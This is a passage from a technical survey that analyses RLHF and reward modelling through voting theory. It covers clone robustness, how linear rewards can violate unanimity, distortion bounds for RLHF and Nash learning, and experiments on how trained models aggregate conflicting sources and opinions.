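The hike now comes first, although seven of the ten people still prefer the museum to it. The hike does well against films and the museum does badly, so every extra film answer helps the hike. The ranking again depends on the sampling distribution $D$. If museum and hike are equally common, the museum leads only when films make up less than 40 per cent of the sampled answers.

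Paraphrases can also help the answer they repeat. In the example with five people and three colours, red leads blue by 7 votes to 6, but adding three rewordings of blue would put blue ahead by 13.5 to 13.

Voting theorists have studied this problem since Nicolaus Tideman described it in 1987. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) explains that two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone leaves the result unchanged, except that the remaining clone may win in its place. Few well-known rules pass this test, and Borda's rule fails it.

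Language models seldom produce exact duplicates, and developers can merge those that appear. Near-duplicates are harder to handle, and Halpern and colleagues expect them to be common because a model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore define a version of the axiom for reward models. They represent each answer by a list of numbers, its embedding, and measure how far apart two embeddings are. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every list of answers and every tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon>0$ such that adding an answer $y'$ within $\varepsilon$ of an existing answer $y$ guarantees

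$$|r'(y)-r'(y')|\le\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad|r'(z)-r(z)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every original answer } z,$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the scores before and after the addition. This asks for more than Tideman's axiom, because all the scores must stay nearly the same and not only the winner. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training fails the test. The proof uses the same three rankings as the weekend example, in the same proportions, but with annotators who sometimes choose the answer they like less.

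### Weighting answers by their distinctness

Procaccia and colleagues repair the loss by giving crowded answers less weight. Let $S$ be the space of all possible answers, and let $w(y)$ be the fraction of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other answer on the list. Their weighted loss is

$$-\sum_{y,z}w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2 .$$

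Its minimiser ranks each answer $y$ by a weighted Borda score, $\sum_z w(z)\,P(y\succ z)$. If the two film answers split the weight that one film answer had before, the museum returns to first place.

The weight need not split evenly between an answer and its near-copy. In one of the paper's examples, $S$ is a unit square with answers at three of its corners, and the answer at $(1,1)$ has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added at $(0.9,1)$, the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. This does little harm, since annotators treat the two almost alike and their combined weight of 0.42 is close to 0.375. The combined weight gets closer to 0.375 as the copy moves closer to the original.

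The proof that the weighted loss is robust assumes that annotators' rewards change only gradually as the embedding changes. This is reasonable when a word is replaced by a synonym, but doubtful when "not" is added, since that may barely change the embedding yet reverse what annotators think of the answer.

The result also depends on the choice of $S$. Procaccia and colleagues show that their loss approximates the one a developer would get by comparing answers from all over the space, so in effect it replaces the language model's sampling distribution with a uniform draw from $S$. In the weekend example, the museum wins if films occupy less than 40 per cent of the space, but the votes don't determine what that share should be. Halpern and colleagues likewise describe the guarantee as relative to a fixed geometry. The guarantee protects the ranking from accidental repetition, but developers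 still have to decide which answers count as similar.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both losses on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, the highest-scoring topic under the ordinary loss changed from romance to art, while the scores under the weighted loss hardly changed. For $S$ they used a high-dimensional cube, most of which corresponds to no actual text, though they report similar results for other choices. Because they added the near-copies themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often near-copies distort real reward models.

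Maximal lotteries, the rule behind Nash learning, handle exact copies better. In the weekend example, the lottery gives the museum 40 per cent, the hike 20 per cent and the films 40 per cent in total, however many identical film answers there are. Near-copies can still change the result. Suppose 501 people in 1,000 prefer $y$ to $x$, so the lottery gives $y$ all the probability. If 501 prefer a reworded $x'$ to $y$, and $x'$ also narrowly beats $x$, then $x'$ gets all the probability, even though as few as two people may rank the two wordings differently against $y$.

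Delemazure finds the same weakness in three rules that are independent of exact clones: instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule. With four or more candidates, all three can fail if any voters, however few, rank a third candidate between the near-clones. These failures are worst cases, and in data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberation groups, removing one of two similar candidates changed the result less often the closer the two were to being clones, especially under the clone-independent rules.

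### When every answer shares the same weights

With a separate score for each answer, Bradley–Terry training respects unanimity, as Borda's rule does, provided that each annotator ranks the answers consistently. A real reward model has no such freedom. In the simplest case it computes

$$r_\theta(y)=\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle=\sum_k\theta_k\,\phi_k(y),$$

where $\phi(y)$ is a fixed list of features and training chooses only the weights $\theta$. One way to build such a model is to remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use the numbers that layer would have received as features, and fit one weight to each.

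The shared weights limit which rankings are possible. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only by increasing or decreasing value, which rules out four of the six orders.

The central theorem of *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* concerns losses that penalise each comparison by $\ell\big(r(\text{loser})-r(\text{winner})\big)$, where $\ell$ is convex, takes some value below $\ell(0)$, and is either nowhere decreasing or strictly convex. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses all meet these conditions. For any such loss, there are features and annotators for which the linear reward that minimises the loss ranks an answer below one that every annotator likes less. The theorem assumes that, for each annotator, some linear reward reproduces their ranking, so there is always a linear reward that agrees with every unanimous preference.

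In a small example, five annotators compare four answers. Four of the annotators care only about accuracy, and the fifth cares only about brevity. The features are each answer's length and its accuracy out of 100.

| Answer | Words | Accuracy | Best linear reward | Best separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 95 | 1.71 | 2.65 |
| B | 150 | 90 | 1.13 | 1.87 |
| C | 50 | 41 | −0.03 | 1.38 |
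| D | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers C to D, since C is both shorter and more accurate. The best linear reward nevertheless scores D higher.

The annotators split four to one on every pair except C and D. For such a split, the logistic loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1.39, however much more accurate the winner is. B's 50-point lead in accuracy easily explains its win over D, but A's 5-point lead doesn't explain its equally large win over B well. Because A is also 450 words longer than B, the fit gives length a positive weight, about 0.11 per hundred words, even though no annotator wants longer answers. Compared with D, answer C then loses 0.053 for being shorter and gains only 0.022 for being more accurate.

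The loss includes the unanimous vote for C, but C and D have such similar features that ranking C above D would reduce the penalty very little. The required change in weights would also make the larger gaps fit worse. Separate scores avoid this conflict because training can raise C's score without changing the others.

The example also violates pairwise majority consistency. All the majorities agree with the order A, B, C, D, and a reward that counted only accuracy would produce that order.

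The original proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each. It contains a small error, because the weights given for one group of voters would make them rank two of the six answers in the wrong order. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes the error and says it can be corrected. Giving the second feature a larger weight for those voters fixes it, so the theorem stands.

### Repairs that change the procedure

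One remedy is to train on the majority's choice for each pair, as some developers do. With linear rewards, this restores majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. It doesn't restore unanimity, and neither does any other rule that uses only the winner of each pair. Sometimes no linear reward can reproduce all the majorities, so the rule has to reverse some of them. Because it treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one, for some sets of votes it reverses a preference that everyone shares.

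*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* therefore proposes a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. Among the answers that some linear reward could rank first without contradicting any unanimous preference, the rule gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score, which counts head-to-head victories. It then fixes that place and chooses second place the same way, continuing down the ranking. In the example, it returns A, B, C, D.

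The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency, and a winning answer stays in first place if someone ranks it higher. Each test is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, and the number of tests grows with the square of the number of answers. But applying the rule requires knowing, for every pair of answers, which one the majority prefers and whether the preference is unanimous. The rule also assumes that linear rewards can reproduce the annotators' rankings. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that agrees with every unanimous preference.

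*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* drops that assumption by adding a small correction $\varepsilon_y$ to each answer's linear reward. A linear program finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the solution drops enough of them to break the cycle but keeps every unanimous preference. The accuracy and brevity example needs no correction, provided that the required gap between scores isn't too large.

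The corrections exist only for answers on the list, so they can't help score a new answer. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the mistakes that the linear part makes without the corrections. On real data from group deliberations, the resulting linear reward violated the axioms 16 per cent less often than one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

These methods show that linear rewards and unanimity are compatible. But they replace ordinary training, so they don't support the claim that ordinary training follows a sensible voting rule.

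### Larger models and more even data

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that both axioms can fail even when the reward can be any polynomial of the features up to a fixed degree, with as few as three voters. The construction needs four answers for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic one and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. For any given list of answers, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one its own score, which restores unanimity, but no fixed degree is enough for every list.

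Unanimity can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer if their parameters have a suitable upper limit. Hollender and Kraiczy, who proved these results, conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind current language models. If they are right, Borda's guarantee of unanimity applies to a real reward model only if it is flexible enough to score the relevant answers almost independently.

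Their explanation is that disagreement limits how large the score differences can be. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large gap in either direction, so training can't satisfy everyone by making all the weights bigger. It has to put the limited score difference where that reduces the loss most, which is mostly in comparisons between very different answers or along directions that appear often in the data. In the example, every comparison with A involves a much longer and more accurate answer, and only one comparison involves the small difference between C and D.

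This suggests changing the data so that the difference between the two answers' features points in every direction equally often and always has the same length. If rewards are linear and at least two voters value the features differently, a broad class of losses, including the logistic, then respects unanimous preferences, even on pairs that nobody compared. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary. Developers can easily rescale the lengths, but covering the directions evenly could mean reweighting comparisons or collecting many more of them.

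Majority consistency can fail even with such data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this failure is always a defect, because the axiom lets a bare majority decide everything when a compromise might be better.

The result on even data supports the voting interpretation more than the other repairs do, because developers keep the usual loss. It also makes the interpretation conditional, since whether training respects unanimity depends both on what people prefer and on which comparisons the developers collected.

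### Features decide which answers are distinct

Dong and colleagues study rewards that can be any function of the features, so that two answers must share a score only if their features are identical. They split the loss in excess of the lowest possible value into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

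For each pair, $p$ is the true vote share and $\tilde p$ is the average share over all pairs with the same features. The embedding loss measures how much vote shares differ among pairs with the same features. The agreement cost, described earlier as the misfit caused by cycles, measures how far the averaged shares $\tilde p$ are from fitting a single scale.

In the earlier cycle of three answers, each answer beats the next by two votes to one. If the features distinguish all three, the embedding loss is zero and the best fit gives them equal scores, with an agreement cost of 0.057 per pair. If the features can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the average vote share is one half for every pair. Equal scores fit that perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057. The richer features reveal the cycle but don't make the prediction any better or worse.

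Dong and colleagues conclude that very coarse and very rich features can both be worse than intermediate ones. In experiments on synthetic preferences and on ratings of jokes and sushi, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. The decomposition alone can't explain why the total would rise past that number. If the richer features include the coarser ones, an unrestricted reward function doesn't have to use the added ones, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. A measured rise must have another cause, such as an imperfect fit or a restriction on the scores.

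The decomposition still limits the voting interpretation, because an election starts with a list of candidates, while a reward model's features determine which answers it can treat as different candidates. Two developers with the same votes and the same loss can therefore be running elections with different candidates if their models use different features. Coarse features don't solve the problem of paraphrases either. If both film answers had identical features, they would get the same score, but films would still make up half the list and the hike would still beat the museum.

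## How much welfare pairwise votes can recover

A developer may care less about voting axioms than about whether people like the answers they get. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether tuning on comparisons leads to high average utility, where a person's utility for an answer measures how much she values it. No method can guarantee the highest average, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but gives only indirect evidence of how strongly she prefers it.

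### What an even vote can hide

Suppose each annotator chooses between two answers according to a Bradley–Terry model with her own utilities. If everyone is indifferent, the first answer wins 50 per cent of the comparisons. Now suppose 32.4 per cent of people gain 4 units if they get the first answer instead of the second, and the other 67.6 per cent lose 1 unit. The first answer's share of the vote is

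$$0.324\,\sigma(4)+0.676\,\sigma(-1)\approx 0.324\times0.982+0.676\times0.269\approx 0.50,$$

but people gain 0.62 units from it on average. If we swap the two answers, the vote is still even and the first answer now costs people 0.62 units on average. With one comparison per person, even unlimited data could not distinguish these populations.

As in the earlier example of three annotators, the logistic function gives strong feelings less than proportional weight. A gain of 4 units raises a person's chance of choosing the first answer by 0.48, while a loss of 1 unit lowers it by 0.23, so the gain is four times as large but has only about twice the effect.

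The problem remains if people always choose the answer they like better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for any method of turning such choices into scores, there is a population for which the scores rank answers differently from average utility. A reward model can make this mistake even if, in every pair, a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility. This happens because an answer's Borda score is the share of alternatives each person likes less, averaged across people. A person's favorite answer adds the same amount to its score whether she likes it slightly better than the rest or it would change her life. This is why the reward model in the college chatbot example gives too little weight to the students who need the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

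They also show that the reward model ranks answers by average utility under certain assumptions. Each person's utility for an answer is the population's average plus a random deviation, the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a further mild condition holds. Deviations caused by lapses of attention may fit these assumptions, but those caused by information about the grant do not, because it matters enormously to a few students and hardly at all to the rest.

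### The worst-case loss

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by its distortion, a concept from voting theory. They set every utility between 0 and 1 and assume that a person chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta(u(y)-u(z))\big)$, where $\eta$ measures how sharply choices follow utility. They consider one prompt and allow unlimited comparisons. If $U$ is average utility and $\pi$ is the distribution over answers that a method produces, its distortion is

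$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\max_y U(y)}{U(\pi)}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people in the worst-case population get a third of the average utility they could have had.

In the older literature, where people always choose the answer they prefer, Borda's rule has infinite distortion. Random choices help because people who barely care choose almost at random, so the votes contain some information about intensity. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person judges one pair and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

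$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. If a person would choose an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1 per cent of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and $D(\eta)$ is 2.34.

Their proof uses an example with one good answer among many worse ones. Suppose $\eta=4.6$ and 10.5 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from answer $a$ and nothing from any other. The remaining 89.5 per cent get nothing from $a$ and 0.05 from each of the others. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so the vote between any two answers splits 50 to 50. A method that uses only the votes therefore cannot pick out $a$, although its average utility is 0.105 and that of every other answer is 0.045. The ratio of these averages is 2.33, and it approaches 2.34 as the majority's utility of 0.05 shrinks towards zero.

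Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves this bound exactly. The proof is short. Since the logistic function is steepest at zero, every person's choices satisfy

$$P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u(y)-\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,u(z).$$

We draw $y$ from the Nash policy and $z$ from the policy with the highest average utility, then average the inequality over these draws and over people. The left side cannot be negative, because no policy beats the Nash policy. The highest average utility is therefore at most $\frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-1/2}=D(\eta)$ times the Nash policy's.

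Without a KL penalty, RLHF and DPO put all the probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues then have to use the inequality twice, which gives an upper bound of $D(\eta)^2$ on the loss, or about 5.5 at $\eta=4.6$. They also construct populations in which the loss approaches a factor of $\eta$ as $\eta$ grows. The worst case for RLHF therefore lies between about $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$, compared with about $\eta/2$ for Nash learning.

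### Staying close to the reference model

To study the KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues replace it with an equivalent cap on the KL divergence from the reference model, and compare each method with the best policy under the same cap. Nash learning's bound still holds for any reference model, cap and way of choosing pairs. The same proof works because the Nash policy doesn't lose to any other policy that satisfies the cap.

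The result for RLHF is much worse: its distortion grows at least exponentially in $\eta$. The construction uses three answers, and at $\eta=4.6$ the utilities could be:

| Group | Share of people | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Answer $c$ is the best, but the reference model almost never gives it and the cap prevents tuning from making it common. That leaves $a$, with an average utility of 0.21, and $b$, with 0.05. About 70 per cent of votes between them favour $a$, so Nash learning selects $a$.

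Now suppose the developers sample $c$ for comparison 99 times as often as either of the others. The reward model scores $a$ and $b$ mainly by how often they beat $c$. $a$ does so about 5 per cent of the time and $b$ about 6 per cent, so RLHF moves the probability to $b$, and people get about a quarter of the utility they could have had. At $\eta=10$, with $c$ even more common in the comparisons, a minority of 3 people in 10,000 is enough to cause the same mistake, and people get less than 1/300 of the utility they could have had.

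If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

In these examples, most comparisons involve an answer that the reference model hardly ever gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, and let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities in the comparison data and under the reference model. For a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows like $\eta B$, up to logarithmic factors. If the comparisons come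 from the reference model, the distortion is of order $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant. Developers are close to this case if they collect comparisons of their own model's answers, but may not be if they reuse comparisons of another model's answers.

Nash learning's guarantee is also limited when developers use a penalty instead of a cap, because it compares the tuned model only with policies that are no further from the reference model than the tuned model is. Under a very strong penalty, the tuned model barely moves from the reference model, so it only has to do well against policies almost the same as itself.

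### Asking each person more

With one comparison per person, a developer cannot tell a population of indifferent people from one split between strong, opposing preferences. The difference matters if the developer cares about how utility is spread as well as its average. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone 2 units of utility, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian measure such as the product of people's utilities is higher for the first answer (4 versus 3 for two people).

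Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish between populations that both produce an even vote. If each person's two choices are independent, indifferent people choose the same answer both times in half of all cases. In the population where 32.4 per cent gain 4 units and the rest lose 1, people choose the same answer both times in 72 per cent of cases.

Real people would remember their first choice, so this exact test would rarely work. Halpern and colleagues report more general results by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, who assume that each person's rewards are linear in known features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full mix of preference types in the population. Developers could then maximise any measure of welfare, including an egalitarian one. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues get a similar result, also under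 structural assumptions, by asking people to pick the best of three answers. How long a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly she feels.

Richer data help only if the method uses the extra information. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound of $D(\eta)$ still holds with two or more comparisons per person for a large class of rules, including RLHF and Nash learning. These rules rarely or never choose a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. In the example of the hidden answer, a slight change to the votes turns $a$ into a Condorcet loser, though it still has by far the highest average utility. So a method that reliably maximised average utility would sometimes have to choose a Condorcet loser.

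### When the voters are prompts

Comparisons can fail to identify the best behaviour even if all annotators agree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat prompts as the voters. They describe a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, and tuning as learning which strategy to use on which prompts. Because the model cannot tell all prompts apart, it has to use some strategies on many different prompts.

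Their simplest example has three prompts that the model cannot distinguish. With illustrative numbers, the utilities could be:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The direct strategy beats each of the others on two prompts out of three, so both RLHF and Nash learning choose it. The cautious strategy has the highest total welfare but doesn't come first on any prompt. More comparisons would not help, because the rankings would be the same if the cautious strategy were worth only 0.1 on every prompt, which would make it the worst choice.

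Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem can arise for any pretrained model and any tuning method. If the model has $m$ strategies, there is always some objective for which the best achievable utility is at least order $\sqrt m$ times what the tuned model achieves, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. The theorem assumes that there are far more prompts than strategies or kinds of prompt the model can distinguish. Nobody knows how to count the strategies in a real model, so we can't use this result to calculate the loss for an actual training run.

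Randomness in an annotator's choices doesn't always reduce the welfare loss. If the annotator chooses between two answers with probabilities proportional to the answers' utilities, the loss can be of order $m$. Doubling all the utilities on one prompt would leave every choice probability unchanged, so the votes can't be used to tell which prompts matter most. Gölz and colleagues' bounds avoid this growth because they assume that choices depend on utility differences, measured on the same scale for everyone.

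Zhao and colleagues did a case study of backtracking, where a model stops to check or revise its reasoning. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they found two correct responses, one with backtracking and one without. A language model acting as the annotator preferred the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This supports the idea that comparisons can penalise a cautious strategy on prompts where caution was unnecessary. But the experiment included only correct responses, so backtracking could never be preferred for avoiding an error, and the result doesn't show that ordinary preference data would penalise it overall.

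One remedy is to tell annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. Another is to collect some numerical ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant when each voter supplies a ranking and a number of ratings proportional to $\log^2 m$.

### From worst cases to ordinary training

A distortion of 2.34 means that some population loses more than half of the available utility and, if the assumptions hold, that no population has a distortion much above this. The usual loss may be smaller. One demanding assumption is that $\eta$ is the same for everyone. Choices depend only on $\eta$ multiplied by the utility difference, so a person who chooses more consistently looks exactly like one who cares more.

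The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. In the example of the hidden answer, the average utilities of 0.105 and 0.045 differ by only 0.06. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would leave every vote unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.33 to 1.06.

Most populations also disagree less than in the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measure disagreement as the average utility people would gain if each got her own favourite answer instead of the best common policy. With unlimited data, Nash learning's shortfall in average utility is at most this gain multiplied by $D(\eta)-1$. At $\eta=4.6$, if the gain is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.067. If everyone has the same favourite and the KL cap allows the model to choose it every time, there is no shortfall.

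Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and assumed that each person always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so the theoretical bound was infinite. They compared each method's results for six overlapping groups, including the whole population, with the best fixed mix of coffees for that group. Nash learning's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28. A method that could serve different mixes to different groups reduced it to 1.08. In a second test, a language model played 16 types of reader and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The corresponding figures were 1.36 and 1.07.

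These losses are much smaller than the worst-case theory allows, but a tight KL cap kept every policy, including the benchmark, fairly close to a uniform mix, which left less room for large ratios. In the coffee test, serving the four coffees at random had a worst-group distortion of 1.12, lower than Nash learning's 1.28. Compared with the random mix, Nash learning raised the whole population's average utility but lowered the average for several groups.

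## Experiments: do trained models follow the predicted rule?

The identities and bounds so far describe idealised optima, which a trained network may not reach. Researchers can measure how far it falls short by controlling whose opinions go into training, calculating what the predicted rule would return, and comparing that with the trained model's output.

### Simulated societies of authors

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested pretraining this way with an invented language in which every sentence compares two of 200 items. If the items are tennis players, each sentence means that one player is taller or shorter than another. Each simulated author ranks some of the players by height and writes only comparisons that agree with her ranking, so she never contradicts herself. Her texts include small arguments, such as "A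 is taller than B, and B is taller than C, so A is taller than C."

Each society had 5, 15 or 25 authors, who agreed from the start on the order of none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the players. Authors in half of the societies could write down any comparison they believed, while those in the other half could compare only players fewer than 50 places apart in their ranking. Betz and Richardson created five societies for each of the 24 combinations, 120 in all. The authors in each society contributed equally to a corpus of 101,000 texts. Betz and Richardson then trained a fresh T5 model, a type of network that learns by filling gaps in text, on each corpus.

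Betz and Richardson tested what a model had learned about two players by hiding the word between the players' names and recording the model's probability for "taller". They compared this probability with a vote ratio, in which each author counts as 1 if she could write "taller", 0 if she could write "shorter" and 0.5 if she could write neither. The linear pool should be close to this ratio because the prompt gives no clue about who is writing and all authors write the same amount.

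The probabilities matched the ratios closely when nearly every author took a position, but much less closely when many abstained, especially in small societies. When authors abstain, though, cross-entropy training shouldn't produce exactly the vote ratio. Suppose 3 of 15 authors write that one player is taller than another, and the other 12 never compare them. The vote ratio is $(3+12\times0.5)/15=0.6$, but every sentence in the corpus about this pair has "taller", so the linear pool gives "taller" a probability of 1. The pooling theory therefore predicts some of the mismatch.

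In most societies, the model's probabilities were closer to 0 or 1 than the vote ratios were, which Betz and Richardson call overconfidence. The exceptions were societies with many authors who disagreed strongly. Counting an abstainer as half a vote for each side also affects this finding, because it pulls the ratio towards 0.5. Even a model that matched the text perfectly could therefore look overconfident.

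### The discursive dilemma

Betz and Richardson were mainly interested in why language models contradict themselves. Their explanation is the discursive dilemma, the fact that a majority vote on each of several connected statements can produce an inconsistent set of verdicts even if every voter is consistent. The dilemma needs at least three statements that can't all be true. Here is how ten consistent authors might judge three of them:

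| Authors | Anna is taller than Ben | Ben is taller than Cleo | Cleo is taller than Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share saying yes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The shares in the last row are Betz and Richardson's example of incoherent beliefs. Their rule, taken from fuzzy logic, is that the two lowest of the three numbers must not add up to more than 1. Here those two add up to 1.2, so the beliefs break the rule by 0.2.

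These numbers are, however, consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. Someone who gave the three rankings in the table probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would hold exactly these beliefs. Any ranking of three people makes either one or two of the statements true, so the three probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2, and these add up to 2. An average of complete, consistent rankings always meets this requirement, because each ranking in the average does.

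The contradiction appears only when someone turns the probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts. If one of the five authors in the first row switches to the ranking in the third, the shares become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. A majority then affirms each of the three statements, but no ranking allows all three. This is Condorcet's cycle again, with judgements of fact in place of preferences. A model that always gave the more likely answer would contradict itself, even though its probabilities were coherent.

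Every such case breaks the fuzzy rule, but so do others. Shares of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 break it, although the majority verdicts of no, yes and yes are consistent. Even a single consistent author can break it. Suppose she ranks one player 40 places above a second, and the second 40 places above a third, but can write only about players fewer than 50 places apart. Her vote ratio is 1 on each of the first two comparisons but 0.5 on whether the third player is taller than the first. These add up to 2.5, which breaks both the fuzzy rule and the probability axioms, only because the vote ratio counts a missing comparison as 0.5.

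Some of the trained models broke the fuzzy rule on as many as one in five sets of three statements. Across the 120 societies, the rate of violations in the models correlated with the rate in the vote ratios at $r=0.54$. Betz and Richardson conclude, "for lack of an alternative explanation", that the models were incoherent because they had aggregated judgements one sentence at a time. But the correlation accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation between societies, and there is another possible explanation. Disagreement also makes a corpus harder to learn, so models trained on divided societies may have been less coherent because they fitted their data less well. I trust the evidence that models track vote shares more than the evidence that the dilemma explains their contradictions.

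Betz and Richardson leave open whether disagreement among authors explains contradictions in models trained on natural language. In one of their examples, XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Authors must rarely disagree about latitude in a way that forms such a cycle, so ordinary error seems more likely in this case.

Self-training reduced the violations. Each model generated texts that started from sentences it rated as probable, then trained on the sentences from its highest-scoring texts. Over 600 steps, the violation rate in one group of societies, with 15 authors of very different opinions and limited reach, fell from roughly 15 per cent to less than 4 per cent. Extra training on the original corpus brought no comparable improvement. Self-training also moved the models' beliefs from where pretraining had left them to a new stable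 position, so a model that starts at the linear pool need not stay there.

### Right and wrong answers in one corpus

The simulated societies had no true ranking of the players, so they can't show whether a network favours the truth when its sources conflict. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on contradictory solutions. A model that only matched the frequencies in the data would give the correct solution half the probability.

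A network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent. A more common test, which compares the correct solution with one sampled error, had suggested a much stronger preference of 77.6 per cent. The two results differ because errors come in many forms. Suppose half of the texts give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over five wrong ones. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.1. The right answer then beats any single wrong answer, although the model has no preference for truth. One of Krestnikov's corpora produced this pattern in networks smaller than 86 million parameters. The pairwise test gave 72 to 89 per cent, but the correct answer's total share showed no preference.

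Networks of every size and architecture tested failed to filter out errors that followed a single coherent false rule. One corrupted rule outside the main set of conditions was an exception, and Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule make the difference. Another test drew errors from a fixed list of false rules. When the networks could learn which false rule applied to a problem, the correct answer's share fell below the frequency-matching level in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

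The linear pool is therefore a decent first approximation here, and the departures from it depend on how predictable the errors are. Random mistakes are hard to learn, so models can give them a probability lower than their frequency. A popular misconception is as easy to learn as the truth, and these results give no reason to expect training to discount it.

### Log scores and exact matches

Li and colleagues tested another part of the theory, that a proper loss leads to the linear pool while an exact-match reward leads to the most common answer. They trained two Qwen models, with about 2 and 4 billion parameters, on questions that many people had answered. OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions from surveys of Americans, GlobalOpinionQA contains 2,556 survey questions put to people in different countries, and DICES contains people's judgments of how safe a chatbot's conversations are. They tested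 the models on questions not used for training.

The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If people split 60 to 40, a model that predicts 80 to 20 has a divergence of 0.035, and one that always gives the majority's answer has a divergence of 0.24. For the larger model, the average divergences from the population as a whole were:

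| Training | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| Cross-entropy on people's answers | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| Reward equal to the log score | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| GRPO with an exact-match reward | 0.182 | 0.225 | 0.129 |

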